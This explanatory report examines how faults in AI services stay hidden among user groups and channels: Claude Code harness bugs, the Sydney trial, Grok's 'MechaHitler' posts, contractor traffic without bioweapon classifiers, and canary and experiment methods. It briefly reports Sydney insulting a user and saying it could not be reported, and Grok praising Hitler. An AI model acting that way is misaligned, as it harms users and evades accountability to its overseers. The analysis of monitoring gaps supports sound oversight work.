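Mike Hearn, an outside critic whose comment InfoQ also quotes, pointed to a more ordinary problem, an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single pieces of code. He observed that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed the results, and that the company's remedies relied on more evaluations. He has a point about the shortcut for ranking tokens, because a ranking, unlike a chatbot's answer, is either right or wrong. The code that Anthropic sent to the compiler's engineers gave correct results on an ordinary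 processor, so a test could have checked the ranking against those results. But the bug came and went with the batch size and the neighbouring operations, so a unit test that ran the ranking by itself might well have missed it.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The faults of spring 2026 were in the harness, the software around the model that assembles its input and carries out its commands, rather than in the servers. Anthropic traced them to three changes that affected Claude Code, the Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Developers who sent requests directly to the API had none of these problems. Willison (2026) wrote that the two months of complaints were grounded in real problems, but that the models themselves were not to blame.

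The first change was a deliberate reduction in Claude Code's default effort. Anthropic had set the default to high when it released Opus 4.6 in February, but some users then found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less waiting on most tasks. On 4 March the company therefore made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and explained why in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and on 7 April Anthropic reversed the change and called it the wrong trade-off.

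The second change contained the bug that deleted the model's reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for its previous edits are available on each turn. It also uses prompt caching, which stores the processed part of a conversation to make the next request faster and cheaper. The cache discards a conversation after a period of inactivity, and the servers must then process it all again. On 26 March Anthropic tried to make this cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was meant to delete the old reasoning once and then continue as before.

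The bug deleted the old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, that counted as a new turn, so the bug also deleted the reasoning behind the current step. The model kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do. Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 said it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Each deletion also changed the conversation so that it no longer matched the cache, and the servers had to reprocess more text. Anthropic believes this is why other users complained of reaching their usage limits too quickly. The two kinds of complaint looked unrelated until they were traced to the same bug, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April.

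The third change was an instruction that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April, the day it released Opus 4.7. The new model tended to write at length, and the instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the model worse at coding. It applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as well as Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

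| Dates in 2026 | Faults present |
|---|---|
| 4 to 26 March | Lower default effort |
| 26 March to 7 April | Lower default effort and deleted reasoning |
| 7 to 10 April | Deleted reasoning |
| 10 to 16 April | None, for users who had updated |
| 16 to 20 April | Length limit |

Only the first two faults overlapped, for 12 days, but the gaps were short, and at least one of the three was present on 41 of the 47 days from 4 March to 20 April. A user who experienced all three would have had little reason to suspect separate faults. When Anthropic restored the higher effort on 7 April, the model was still forgetful in long-running sessions, so users could easily have thought the repair had failed.

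Slow explanations also give people time to suspect other causes. In 2025 Anthropic had to deny that it lowered the quality of its models when demand was high. In 2026 a commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) suspected that the company had cleared idle sessions to save itself money rather than to reduce waiting times. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected any suggestion that it had not been open with its users, and pointed to the postmortem. Anthropic said it made the change to shorten waits and lower users' costs. Outsiders cannot check whether its own costs were also a factor, but the answer would not change how the bug escaped notice.

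### The bug that staff could not reproduce

Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use of Claude Code by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug that deleted the model's reasoning. Once the company began looking for the cause, it took more than a week to find and confirm it. Anthropic attributes this partly to two unrelated changes. One was a server-side experiment with message queuing that included only staff, and the other was the change to how the model's reasoning was displayed, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

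These two obstacles call for different remedies. The queuing experiment made staff unlike customers. If a few thousand employees all belong to an experiment that interferes with a bug, their combined experience is worth little more than that of one employee, because they all share the same blind spot. (Anthropic did not explain how the experiment interfered.)

The display change, however, was also in the builds that customers used, so testers who installed the public build could still easily miss the bug. Suppose that 20% of sessions are idle for more than an hour at some point, and that the display change suppresses the bug in 90% of those. Then 2% of all sessions show it. With a million sessions a day, that is 20,000 faulty sessions, enough to generate many complaints. A tester who runs 30 sessions the way customers do has a 45% chance of seeing the bug at least once, but one who opens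 a new session and stops testing within an hour can't see it, because the session is never idle for long enough.

Staff builds can differ from public ones in many other ways. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the code contained dozens of feature flags for capabilities that seemed finished but customers did not yet have. Medina, in *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis*, found that the internal builds already included the same length limits of 25 and 100 words that Anthropic gave to everyone on 16 April. These limits had reduced the model's output by about 1.2%.

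If Medina is right, employees had been working under the length limits for at least two weeks before customers got them, which fits Anthropic's statement that it tested the instruction internally for several weeks. Employees apparently didn't notice the harm, even though they had the relevant part of the configuration first. Their builds may not have included the other prompt changes that the instruction combined with, or the harm may have been too small to notice in daily work, where nobody does the same task under two prompts.

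Employees probably also use the product differently from customers. They know it well, are more likely to change the default effort setting, and can learn from colleagues when to start a new session. These differences are not in the postmortem, but they would exist even if every employee ran the exact public build and belonged to no experiment.

Customers eventually provided evidence that the internal tests had not. Anthropic credits people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online with ultimately making the repairs possible. A reproducible example includes much of the user's configuration, which ordinary complaints rarely do.

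### How much do differences between users explain?

One way to judge is to ask whether Anthropic would have found each fault sooner if it had reached everybody.

Differences between configurations almost certainly made the misrouting harder to detect. For more than three weeks it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation. Complaints jumped on the day that share began to rise, as one would expect if the small share had been hiding the problem, although the two other server faults had started a few days earlier and may have contributed. Differences between configurations also made the compiler fault considerably harder to detect, since it appeared only on one type of chip and only with some models and batch sizes. Its random behaviour would have made it hard to diagnose in any case.

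The corrupted output is a less clear case. It affected only some users, but a computer can easily find Thai characters in an English answer, whoever receives it. Anthropic had no check for this at the time and has since added one. Such a check might have caught the fault even if it had affected very few users.

Anthropic knew when it had lowered the default effort, and it had told its users about the change. It took 34 days to reverse the change because it had judged the trade-off worthwhile and changed its mind only after hearing from many customers. Averages may have contributed to that judgement. The internal tests found much shorter waits on most tasks, but a small average loss of intelligence can include a serious loss on hard tasks if easy tasks are unaffected. That difference is between tasks, however, so it would exist even if every user had the same configuration.

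The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning is the strongest evidence that configuration mattered. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, on an affected model, and in a client where the display change did not suppress it. An additional experiment made it harder for staff to notice. If the bug had affected every session from the first turn, it is hard to believe that it would have lasted a day of use inside Anthropic. It was also hard to catch in review because it arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of the conversation, the API and the model's reasoning, so a reviewer who looked at only one component could miss it. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

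Differences between users explain almost nothing about the delay in detecting the harm from the length limit. Everyone who used Claude Code with one of the three models got the limit, and it passed the evaluations Anthropic ran before release because they covered too little. The company discovered the harm only while investigating the earlier complaints, when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and scored the results on a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

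Even the right evaluation needs to be large to detect such a drop. If the model's score falls from 70% to 67%, the usual sample-size formula gives about 3,800 independent attempts with each version of the prompt. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces this number, but a few hundred tasks, each attempted once per version, could easily miss the difference. Anthropic did not say how large its evaluation sets were, or whether the 3% was a relative drop or a drop of three percentage points.

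Anthropic also did not publish what share of traffic was affected in 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much unaffected traffic diluted the effect of the deleted reasoning, although they can do this for the misrouted requests of 2025.

### What Anthropic promised to change

The remedies from the two postmortems fit the faults to differing degrees.

| Promised change | Fault it addresses |
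|---|---|
| **September 2025** | |
| Evaluations that better separate working from broken servers | All three server faults |
| Continuous quality evaluations on the live service | Misrouting |
| Better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy | Slow diagnosis of all three |
| A test for unexpected characters before deployment | Corrupted output |
| Exact ranking of tokens, and a repair of the compiler with its developers | Compiler fault |
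| **April 2026** | |
| More staff on the exact public build | Deleted reasoning |
| An improved code reviewer that can see more repositories | Deleted reasoning |
| Broad evaluations of each model for every change to the system prompt, with line-by-line removal | Length limit |
| Tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit | Length limit |
| Changes meant for one model restricted to that model | Length limit |
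| Waiting periods, broader evaluations and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence | Lower default effort and length limit |

The September 2025 changes did not prevent the problems of spring 2026 because they were aimed at the servers. A quality evaluation that sends a new task to the live service will catch a misrouted request, but it does not test a Claude Code session that is resumed after an hour idle. The changes may still have helped in 2026, when Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API and servers were unaffected and had only the harness left to search.

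Moving staff to the public build, the remedy that most directly addresses differences between users, would have solved only part of the problem. The queuing experiment ran on the servers, which can include an employee's account in an experiment whatever build the employee has installed. The display change was already in the public build. To reproduce customers' complaints reliably, some employees would need ordinary accounts with no internal experiments, and would need to use them as customers do, including taking long breaks.

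Two of the other promises increase the number of configurations. If Anthropic restricts a prompt change to one model, users of different models get different prompts. During a gradual rollout, even users of the same model can get different prompts. Both measures limit how many people a bad change can harm, but they also increase dilution, and engineers disagree about whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

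In July 2026, according to Willison, the Claude Code team still gave new features to Anthropic employees first and released only those that employees kept using. This is a reasonable way to test whether a feature is useful, but a weaker way to test whether it is safe to release, because employees may not have the configuration in which it fails. The team had also cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80%, which leaves far fewer lines to test one by one.

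## What can regional trials, separate apps and special access channels hide?

When Claude's users complained in 2025 and 2026, Anthropic at least knew which product they were using and could count their requests. An operator may lack even that information when it serves some people through a regional trial, a separate app or a special access arrangement. Because the operator sets these boundaries itself, it can usually tell which side a request came from, which it often can't do when a fault is tied to the user's own machine. It should therefore be easy to count bad responses by region, app or channel, but someone has to do the counting, and anyone who notices a problem on one side has to be able to reach the people on the other side who can fix it.

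### The Sydney trials

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a search assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Journalists and other testers soon published conversations in which it argued with users, insulted them and called itself Sydney. Microsoft and OpenAI raced to reassure the public (Fortune, 2023). But a user in India had already complained about the same behaviour on Microsoft's own support forum on 23 November 2022, about eleven weeks before the preview. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) credits Ben Schmidt, an information designer outside Microsoft, with finding the complaint.

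The user had told the chatbot that Sophia, a humanoid robot project, was better than Bing's AI. The chatbot became rude, and when the user threatened to report it, it replied in part, "You cannot report me to anyone" (The Decoder, *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*). This was nearly true. When a second user wrote on the forum that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely, the customer service representative answered that she wasn't sure she understood the post and asked whether it concerned a Bing issue (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*).

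Users saw the problem first, and the team building Bing Chat apparently did not know about it. After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team seemed to have missed some cases.

The complaint more likely failed to reach the right team because few people at Microsoft knew about the trial than because of a language barrier, since the posts that Matsakis quotes are in English. Matsakis notes that the company did not at first reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India. A support agent who has never heard of a product can't pass a complaint about it to the right team. The user couldn't help the agent much either, and even misspelled the chatbot's name as "Sidney" in the title of the post.

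The team may also have been looking for other problems. A reader of the AI researcher Gary Marcus's newsletter copied more of Parakhin's remarks into the comments. In those remarks, Parakhin calls the behaviour a genuine surprise and says the team had concentrated on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI). Another reader quoted an Associated Press interview in which Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of Bing, described Sydney as an early prototype that Microsoft had tried in India and other smaller markets.

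Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew before the launch. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023), a Bloomberg report, states that the company had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive responses that dated back to November. If so, somebody there had noticed them, which is hard to reconcile with Parakhin's "zero". But the spokesperson quoted in the report said only that the earlier tests had informed the new preview and that the company continued to tune its techniques. That statement doesn't show that Microsoft had seen the forum thread.

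| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 | A spokesperson confirmed it to Matsakis |
| Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models | A spokesperson confirmed it to Bloomberg |
| Microsoft's team missed some complaints from the trials | Parakhin acknowledged it |
| The chatbot of November 2022 ran on the same model as the preview | Unproven, and Microsoft's phrase "earlier models" suggests otherwise |
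| Microsoft knew about the hostile replies before the launch | Bloomberg reported it, but Parakhin's first statement contradicts it |
| The complaint would have changed the launch if it had reached the team | Inference |

A complaint that a search engine had told a customer "you are irrelevant and doomed" was enough to show that something was wrong, even though one complaint from a trial of unknown size is almost no guide to how often the chatbot insulted people. Microsoft's team could have tried the same conversation on the newer model. If the new model had behaved well, the complaint would have been out of date, and if not, Microsoft would have had eleven weeks to work on the problem.

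The overall approval rate would have been a poor substitute for reading the post. After a week of the preview, with testers in more than 169 countries, Microsoft reported a rate of 77%. If one conversation in a thousand had turned hostile, and all those users had disapproved, the rate would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The original thread is no longer on Microsoft's site, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy. Without that copy, outsiders' best evidence of what the trial's users saw would be press quotations.

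### Grok on X and in its own app

xAI's chatbot Grok publicly replies to posts on the social network X through the account @grok. People can also talk to Grok privately. On 8 July 2025, the public account praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI blamed software between X and the model. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that it had changed an "upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The change unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that were no longer supposed to be in use, and these affected how @grok interpreted posts on X. In xAI's statement, quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company explained that this made the bot susceptible to the content of existing posts, including extremist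 ones. It described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". The change was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time the next day.

Users of X saw the problem first, and xAI could easily learn of it from them because the bot made its mistakes in public, under its own name, where anyone could copy them. If the same fault had affected only private conversations, each person would have seen one strange answer without knowing whether anyone else had received one. The Indian user of Sydney was in roughly that position.

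However, people who tested Grok anywhere else might have found nothing wrong. If xAI's account is right, testing the model alone would have given normal results throughout those 16 hours, because the faulty instructions were added before the request reached the model. xAI seems to have acted on this view, since it froze the X account while private chat remained available, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

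There were other explanations at the time. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), written before xAI gave its account, pointed to a change in Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, which told the bot not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. Three days later he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). The foundation model is the underlying language model, which xAI had said was not the cause.

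Musk's post and xAI's statement can both be partly right, because a change in instructions can trigger behaviour that the model's training had already made likely. To show that the model didn't contribute, xAI would have to give the same faulty instructions to other models and get equally bad answers. It would also have to give Grok the same posts with and without the update to show that the update was the trigger. Comparing Grok's public replies with its private chat answers is a rough version of this second test, provided both came from the same model. But outsiders couldn't read other people's private answers, so the lack of a scandal about them is weak evidence that they were fine.

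xAI removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new system prompt. Publication allows outsiders to check the standing instructions, but it doesn't necessarily show them what other software adds to the model's input. On xAI's account, that was where the fault lay.

Safeguards can also differ between apps. In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's image editing, which people had used to make sexualised pictures of real people, and reporters found that the restrictions applied differently on X and in the separate Grok app. Someone who checked only X would have got the wrong idea of what Grok still allowed, probably because a restriction announced for "Grok" depended on where a request was made. The people shown in the pictures were among those who needed to know, whichever app had made the pictures.

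Uneven restrictions also distort the figures, because users can move. Suppose people make 1,000 abusive edits a day on X and 100 in the app. The operator then blocks most of them on X, where the number falls to 50, but some users switch to the app, where the number rises to 600. Abusive edits have fallen by 95% on X but by only 41% in total, from 1,100 to 650. An operator that looks only at X will badly overestimate its success.

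### Contractors outside the filters

AI companies pay large numbers of contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers. Some do *red-teaming*, in which they try to provoke harmful responses. Anthropic's contractors work through what it calls human feedback platforms, which it accesses through outside vendors.

In May 2025 Anthropic began to deploy models with classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. On 14 August 2026 it disclosed in that month's *Risk Report* (2026) that these classifiers had not run on any traffic from the human feedback platforms until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the details. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges, or some 400,000 a day. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations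 with the models.

The cause was a flag intended only for internal use. Such a flag is legitimate for staff who study a model's dangerous knowledge, because they need the model to answer. But this one also switched off logging, so there was no record of what the classifiers would have caught. Finding any harmful requests later would have required going back to the raw transcripts.

The contractors were the first people in a position to notice, as they may have received answers that an ordinary customer would not. They had little reason to report this, since a contractor doing red-teaming might well assume that the company had turned the filters off on purpose. The staff responsible for the safeguards and for judging the company's risks needed to know. They would normally have learned of such a problem from the classifier's records, but the flag had removed those too.

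If logging had stayed on, someone would probably have noticed the problem much sooner. Anthropic's later review flagged 1,197 transcripts, or between three and four a day over eleven months. The classifiers wouldn't have flagged exactly the same ones, but they should have been blocking such requests on that channel, so even a few log entries a day would have been a reason to ask why the requests had gone through.

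The gap also affected Anthropic's published risk assessment. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk as very low while the filters were still off for contractors. Anthropic has since written that the report did not consider the human feedback platforms as a source of risk, and it now rates the risk at that time as low.

### What the later review can establish

For the review, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent through the platforms in the affected period and flag harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could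 serve harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is good evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker evidence against a single harmful conversation. If Sonnet 5 detects 80% of harmful conversations (an invented figure) and there had been ten, the chance that it missed them all would be about one in ten million. If there had been only one, the chance that it missed it would be 20%. A single case matters more with biological weapons than with most faults, because one capable person could do great harm.

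The red-teaming transcripts could also hide real misuse. Anthropic acknowledges that, before April 2026, someone with harmful intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Their questions would have looked like everyone else's in that group. If five of the 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had a 66% chance of including none of them. Even a reader who opened one might not have been able to tell whether the contractor's interest was real or acted.

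Anthropic learned of a second incident on the same platforms through an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and had used models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had already been open for several weeks.

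Anthropic wrote that discovering the classifier gap suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) agrees that this should be the main worry and adds that such mistakes often last a long time and operate at a large scale. thezvi still finds it reasonable, for now, to call the biological risk low. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring coverage differs between channels more generally.

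### A quiet slice and an unwatched one

Breaking down the figures by user group reveals a fault that is diluted in the overall figures, but only if the group is monitored. The row for Anthropic's contractors would have shown zero blocked requests and zero flagged conversations whatever they had typed.

To see how much evidence a count of zero provides, suppose an operator initially believes there is a 10% chance that a channel contains five harmful conversations and a 90% chance that it contains none. The classifier never flags harmless conversations, and it has flagged nothing in this channel.

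| Chance of detecting each harmful conversation | Chance of a zero if there are five | Chance that there are five, given a zero |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.35% |
| 10% | 59% | 6.2% |
| 0% (classifier off) | 100% | 10% |

With a good classifier running, the zero almost rules out the five conversations. With the classifier off, the operator would have seen a zero whether or not those conversations took place, so the probability stays at 10%, whether the zero comes from one unwatched exchange or 133 million.

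Parakhin's "literally zero negative feedback" belongs near the bottom of this table. At least two users of the Sydney trial complained, but a complaint had to get past a support agent who didn't know what it was about. The figure counted only the complaints that reached the team, so it could have been zero even if the chatbot had insulted thousands of people.

Counting unmonitored exchanges can also make the rest of a product look safer. If classifiers flag 9,000 of 900 million exchanges, the rate is 10 per million. If the total also includes 100 million exchanges that no classifier has checked, the rate appears to improve by a tenth, to 9 per million. The denominator should include only exchanges that the classifier scored.

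Comparisons between companies need the same caution. Anthropic said that it published its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps, and The Next Web noted that no rival had released anything comparable about its own safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell a rival that looked carefully and found nothing from one that never looked, although the first is in a much better position.

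An operator can tell whether a channel with no alerts is being monitored by comparing how many exchanges it served with how many the classifier scored. For Anthropic's contractors, the counts would have been about 400,000 exchanges served a day and none scored, a gap large enough to notice on the first day. These counts show only whether the classifier is running. To check that its alerts also reach someone, the operator can test every channel with a harmless message that the classifier is built to flag, and see whether the alert arrives.

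## How do reliability engineers keep a staged release readable?

Site reliability engineering is the branch of software engineering that keeps large online services running. Its engineers may change a service many times a day, and each change reaches only part of it at first. When something breaks, they have to work out which of several recent changes caused it, a question that occupied Anthropic for weeks. Their standard method is the canary, a difference between users that they deliberately create and record.

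### Canary analysis step by step

Engineers choose which part of the service gets the new version, then plot its error rate separately from the old version's. In an example from Google, 5% of requests go to a release that fails on 20% of them. The error rate of the whole service is then about 1%, which engineers could mistake for ordinary trouble. Separate plots show 20% for the new version and near zero for the old one. This works only if the monitoring system records which version answered each request, so engineers have to set this up before the release.

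Engineers also choose a control to compare with the canary, and it need not be all the rest of the service. If the canary runs on newer machines than everything else, comparing the two will show the effects of the machines as well as the release. Davidovič and Beyer describe Google's automated system for judging canaries, in which the release software can specify exactly which processes to compare, for example three with the new version and ten without it.

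Engineers then compare both groups over the same period. Google's system needs at least five minutes of data. The alternative is to replace the old version everywhere and compare the service before and after, but time is one of the biggest causes of change in any measure. Suppose 2% of responses are bad at weekends and 2.5% on weekdays, when people bring harder work. A harmless release on Monday morning will seem to have raised the rate of bad responses by a quarter. A simultaneous control avoids this error because both groups get the harder work. Engineers may notice a fault sooner with a before-and-after comparison, because no unaffected traffic dilutes it, but every user is exposed to the fault in the meantime.

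Old data can also enter a canary comparison by accident. If engineers judge a 30-minute canary by the number of errors in the past hour, that count includes 30 minutes from before the canary started. An unrelated burst of errors in those 30 minutes can make a good release fail the comparison. Google advises using measures that cover no more time than the canary itself.

Google's engineers rank possible measures by how well they indicate problems users would notice, and keep the top few, perhaps a dozen at most. Crashes and failed requests are good candidates. Processor use is usually a poor one, because it can rise without affecting users. In Google's system, one failed check fails the whole release, so with 12 independent checks at the usual 5% significance level, a harmless release would fail 46% of the time.

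The system returns a verdict of pass or fail rather than a probability, because each team would need its own rule for acting on a probability. It also learns which failures are normal for a given service and ignores them, so if engineers keep retrying a release with a dangerous fault, the system eventually treats the fault as normal and stops flagging it. Some engineers have also disregarded a fail verdict and released a broken version.

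Davidovič and Beyer report that the system evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day and had probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. Teams that did not use it wrote noticeably more postmortems, but that comparison is weak evidence because teams that adopt such a system may already be more careful. Google considered a proper experiment that would ignore the system's "fail" verdicts for some releases, but did not expect a clear result because so many other things affect the size of an outage.

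### How large, how long and how many at once

Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, and a faulty release doubles its rate of bad responses from 2% to 4%. By the earlier arithmetic, engineers need about 1,140 requests from the canary and as many from the control to detect the increase. A canary with 1% of traffic receives that many in 2.7 hours, and one with 10% receives them in 16 minutes.

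With either canary, about 1,140 requests go to the faulty version before the engineers have their evidence. If undoing the release then takes half an hour, about 210 more requests reach the faulty version with the small canary and 2,100 with the large one. The large canary also runs for only 16 minutes, so it covers one short part of one day. Google notes that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so a short canary at a quiet time would miss them. A 16-minute canary would also have missed the Claude Code bug that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour.

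Subtle faults are a reason to use a larger canary. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.2% takes 81,000 requests per group. The 1% canary needs eight days to collect that many, while the 10% canary needs 19 hours. A company that releases every day can't wait eight days. Google compromises by running the canary in stages. A very small group gets the release first, while engineers watch for crashes and failed requests. If the release passes, a larger group gets it, and the engineers look at measures that need more data.

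Google strongly advises against running two canaries at once. Suppose two releases each take a separate 5% of traffic, and each is compared with all other traffic as its control. Release B fails on 20% of its requests. Since B's traffic makes up about a nineteenth of A's control, the control's error rate rises by 1.05 percentage points. If release A has a fault that raises its error rate by one point, its canary looks slightly better than its control, and it passes. If the two canaries share the same machines instead, A may fail its check because of B's fault.

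### Keeping simultaneous experiments apart

Large companies can't follow that advice for every change, because they run hundreds of experiments at a time. *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Tang, Agarwal, O'Brien and Meyer, 2010) describes the system Google built to handle this. It divides a product's settings into *layers*. Settings that could clash, such as text colour and background colour, go in the same layer, and each user can be in only one experiment per layer. To assign a user to a group in each layer, the system computes an effectively random number from the user's identifier and the layer's name. A user's group in one layer therefore gives no information about their group in another.

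Suppose an AI company tests a new system prompt in one layer and a new router in another, each on half of its users. The new router doubles the rate of bad responses from 2% to 4%. Half of the people with each prompt have the new router, so both prompt groups average 3%, and the comparison between prompts remains fair. If the company had used one split for both tests, everyone with the new prompt would also have had the new router, and the prompt would have appeared to cause the extra bad responses.

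Layers don't remove faults that need both changes. If the new prompt and new router are faulty only in combination, each test will show a rate of 3% for its new version and 2% for its old one, and each team will think its change is moderately harmful. Someone has to compare all four combinations to see that the rate is 4% with both changes and 2% otherwise.

The assignment also has to be consistent between services. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google is standardising how it allocates and measures experiments across its services, because inconsistent assignment and fragmented records can degrade the results.

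### Counting the users who are missing

Even a well-designed experiment's data can leave out the users it harmed. Suppose a company splits a million users evenly between two versions of an app, and the new version crashes on opening for 1% of its users, before it can report anything. The data then contain 500,000 users of the old version and 495,000 of the new, and the new version may look fine among those 495,000.

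Engineers can detect the problem by comparing the groups' planned and observed sizes. A difference too large to be chance is called a *sample ratio mismatch*. They check for one with a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts depart from the plan. In this example, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a million experiments. The ratio alone isn't enough, because with only 1,000 users, the same percentage loss would leave groups of 500 and 495, a difference chance could easily produce.

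According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, the company's experiment system withholds a test's results until the test passes this check. It raises an alarm if the probability of the gap is below 0.0005. About 6% of Microsoft's tests have a mismatch. In one of them, the MSN website increased the number of rotating cards in a picture display from 12 to 16. Some people used the new version so much that a filter classified them as bots and removed them from the data, which made engagement seem to fall. When engineers corrected this, the result reversed.

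Microsoft's engineers compare a mismatch to a fever because it can have many causes. They usually start by running the check on each slice separately. If only users of one browser are missing, they know where to look for the cause and can often still use the results from the other slices.

### Matching a fault to one of many rollouts

Canaries and experiments start with a known change and look for its effects, but engineers often have to work backwards from a fault to the change that caused it. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for doing this in Microsoft's cloud service Azure, which had more than 300 rollouts a day at the time. On any given day, several components changed at once in about 45% of Azure's clusters of machines.

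Gandalf first sorts error messages into types, because a single error code can cover several unrelated faults, and counting them together makes each harder to detect. It uses the previous 30 days to forecast the number of errors of each type and flags large departures from the forecast. Each fault on a machine then counts as a vote to blame every component updated there beforehand, and as a veto against blaming any component updated there afterwards. Updates made in the hour before the fault get the most weight. The system also drops any component that cannot account for most of the affected machines, with a threshold of 80% in the published tests.

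Suppose 100 machines crash. Update A had reached 95 of them shortly before they crashed. Update B had reached 40 before they crashed and reached another 50 afterward, so it has 40 votes and 50 vetoes. Update C had reached 30, all before they crashed. The vetoes rule out B, and C fails the 80% test because 70 machines crashed without it, so only A remains.

The method depends on different machines getting updates at different times. If all three updates had reached all 100 machines in the same minute, each update would have received the same number of votes. Differences between configurations make faults hard to notice, but here they also provide the evidence for locating a fault.

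Over about ten months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs customers' virtual machines, and 92.4% of its alarms there were correct. One fault appeared only in a region in the south of France. Another began to crash machines a day after the update that caused it. In a third case, the team responsible for an update insisted that it had not caused the errors and overrode Gandalf. When Gandalf stopped the rollout again at a later stage, the team investigated and found that the update had caused them.

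Li and colleagues report that the system caught 99.8% of bad rollouts for Azure's management services, but that figure looks too high. They also write that it raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. That means it caught 37 of 39 bad rollouts, or about 95%. The 99.8% fits the share of approved rollouts that were sound. One of the two misses involved a component that produced only generic timeout errors instead of specific ones.

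Gandalf can also attribute a failure to the wrong change. In one case, an update deleted an important folder, but nothing failed until a customer's own update tried to use it, and Gandalf attributed the failure to the customer's update.

### An automatic search for the slice

If engineers don't have a list of recent changes, or the cause lies outside the company, they can search the slices directly. *Adtributor* (Bhagwan, Kumar and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that did this for Microsoft's advertising system. In the paper's example, forecast revenue is $100, but only $50 arrives.

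| Slice | Expected revenue | Actual revenue | Share of expected | Share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre X | $94 | $47 | 94% | 94% |
| Data centre Y | $6 | $3 | 6% | 6% |
| PC users | $50 | $49 | 50% | 98% |
| Mobile users | $25 | $1 | 25% | 2% |
| Tablet users | $25 | $0 | 25% | 0% |

The fault is most likely on mobiles and tablets, which have lost nearly all their revenue while PCs are almost unaffected. These devices use both data centres, and X and Y have each lost half their revenue. A simple search would select data centre X because it accounts for $47 of the missing $50, but its loss is larger only because X is larger.

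Adtributor makes this judgement with two quantities. *Explanatory power* is a slice's share of the total change, so X has 94%, and mobiles and tablets together have 98%. *Surprise* measures how much a slice's share of the total has shifted. If p is the expected share and q the actual share, then

surprise = ½ [p log₂(2p / (p + q)) + q log₂(2q / (p + q))]

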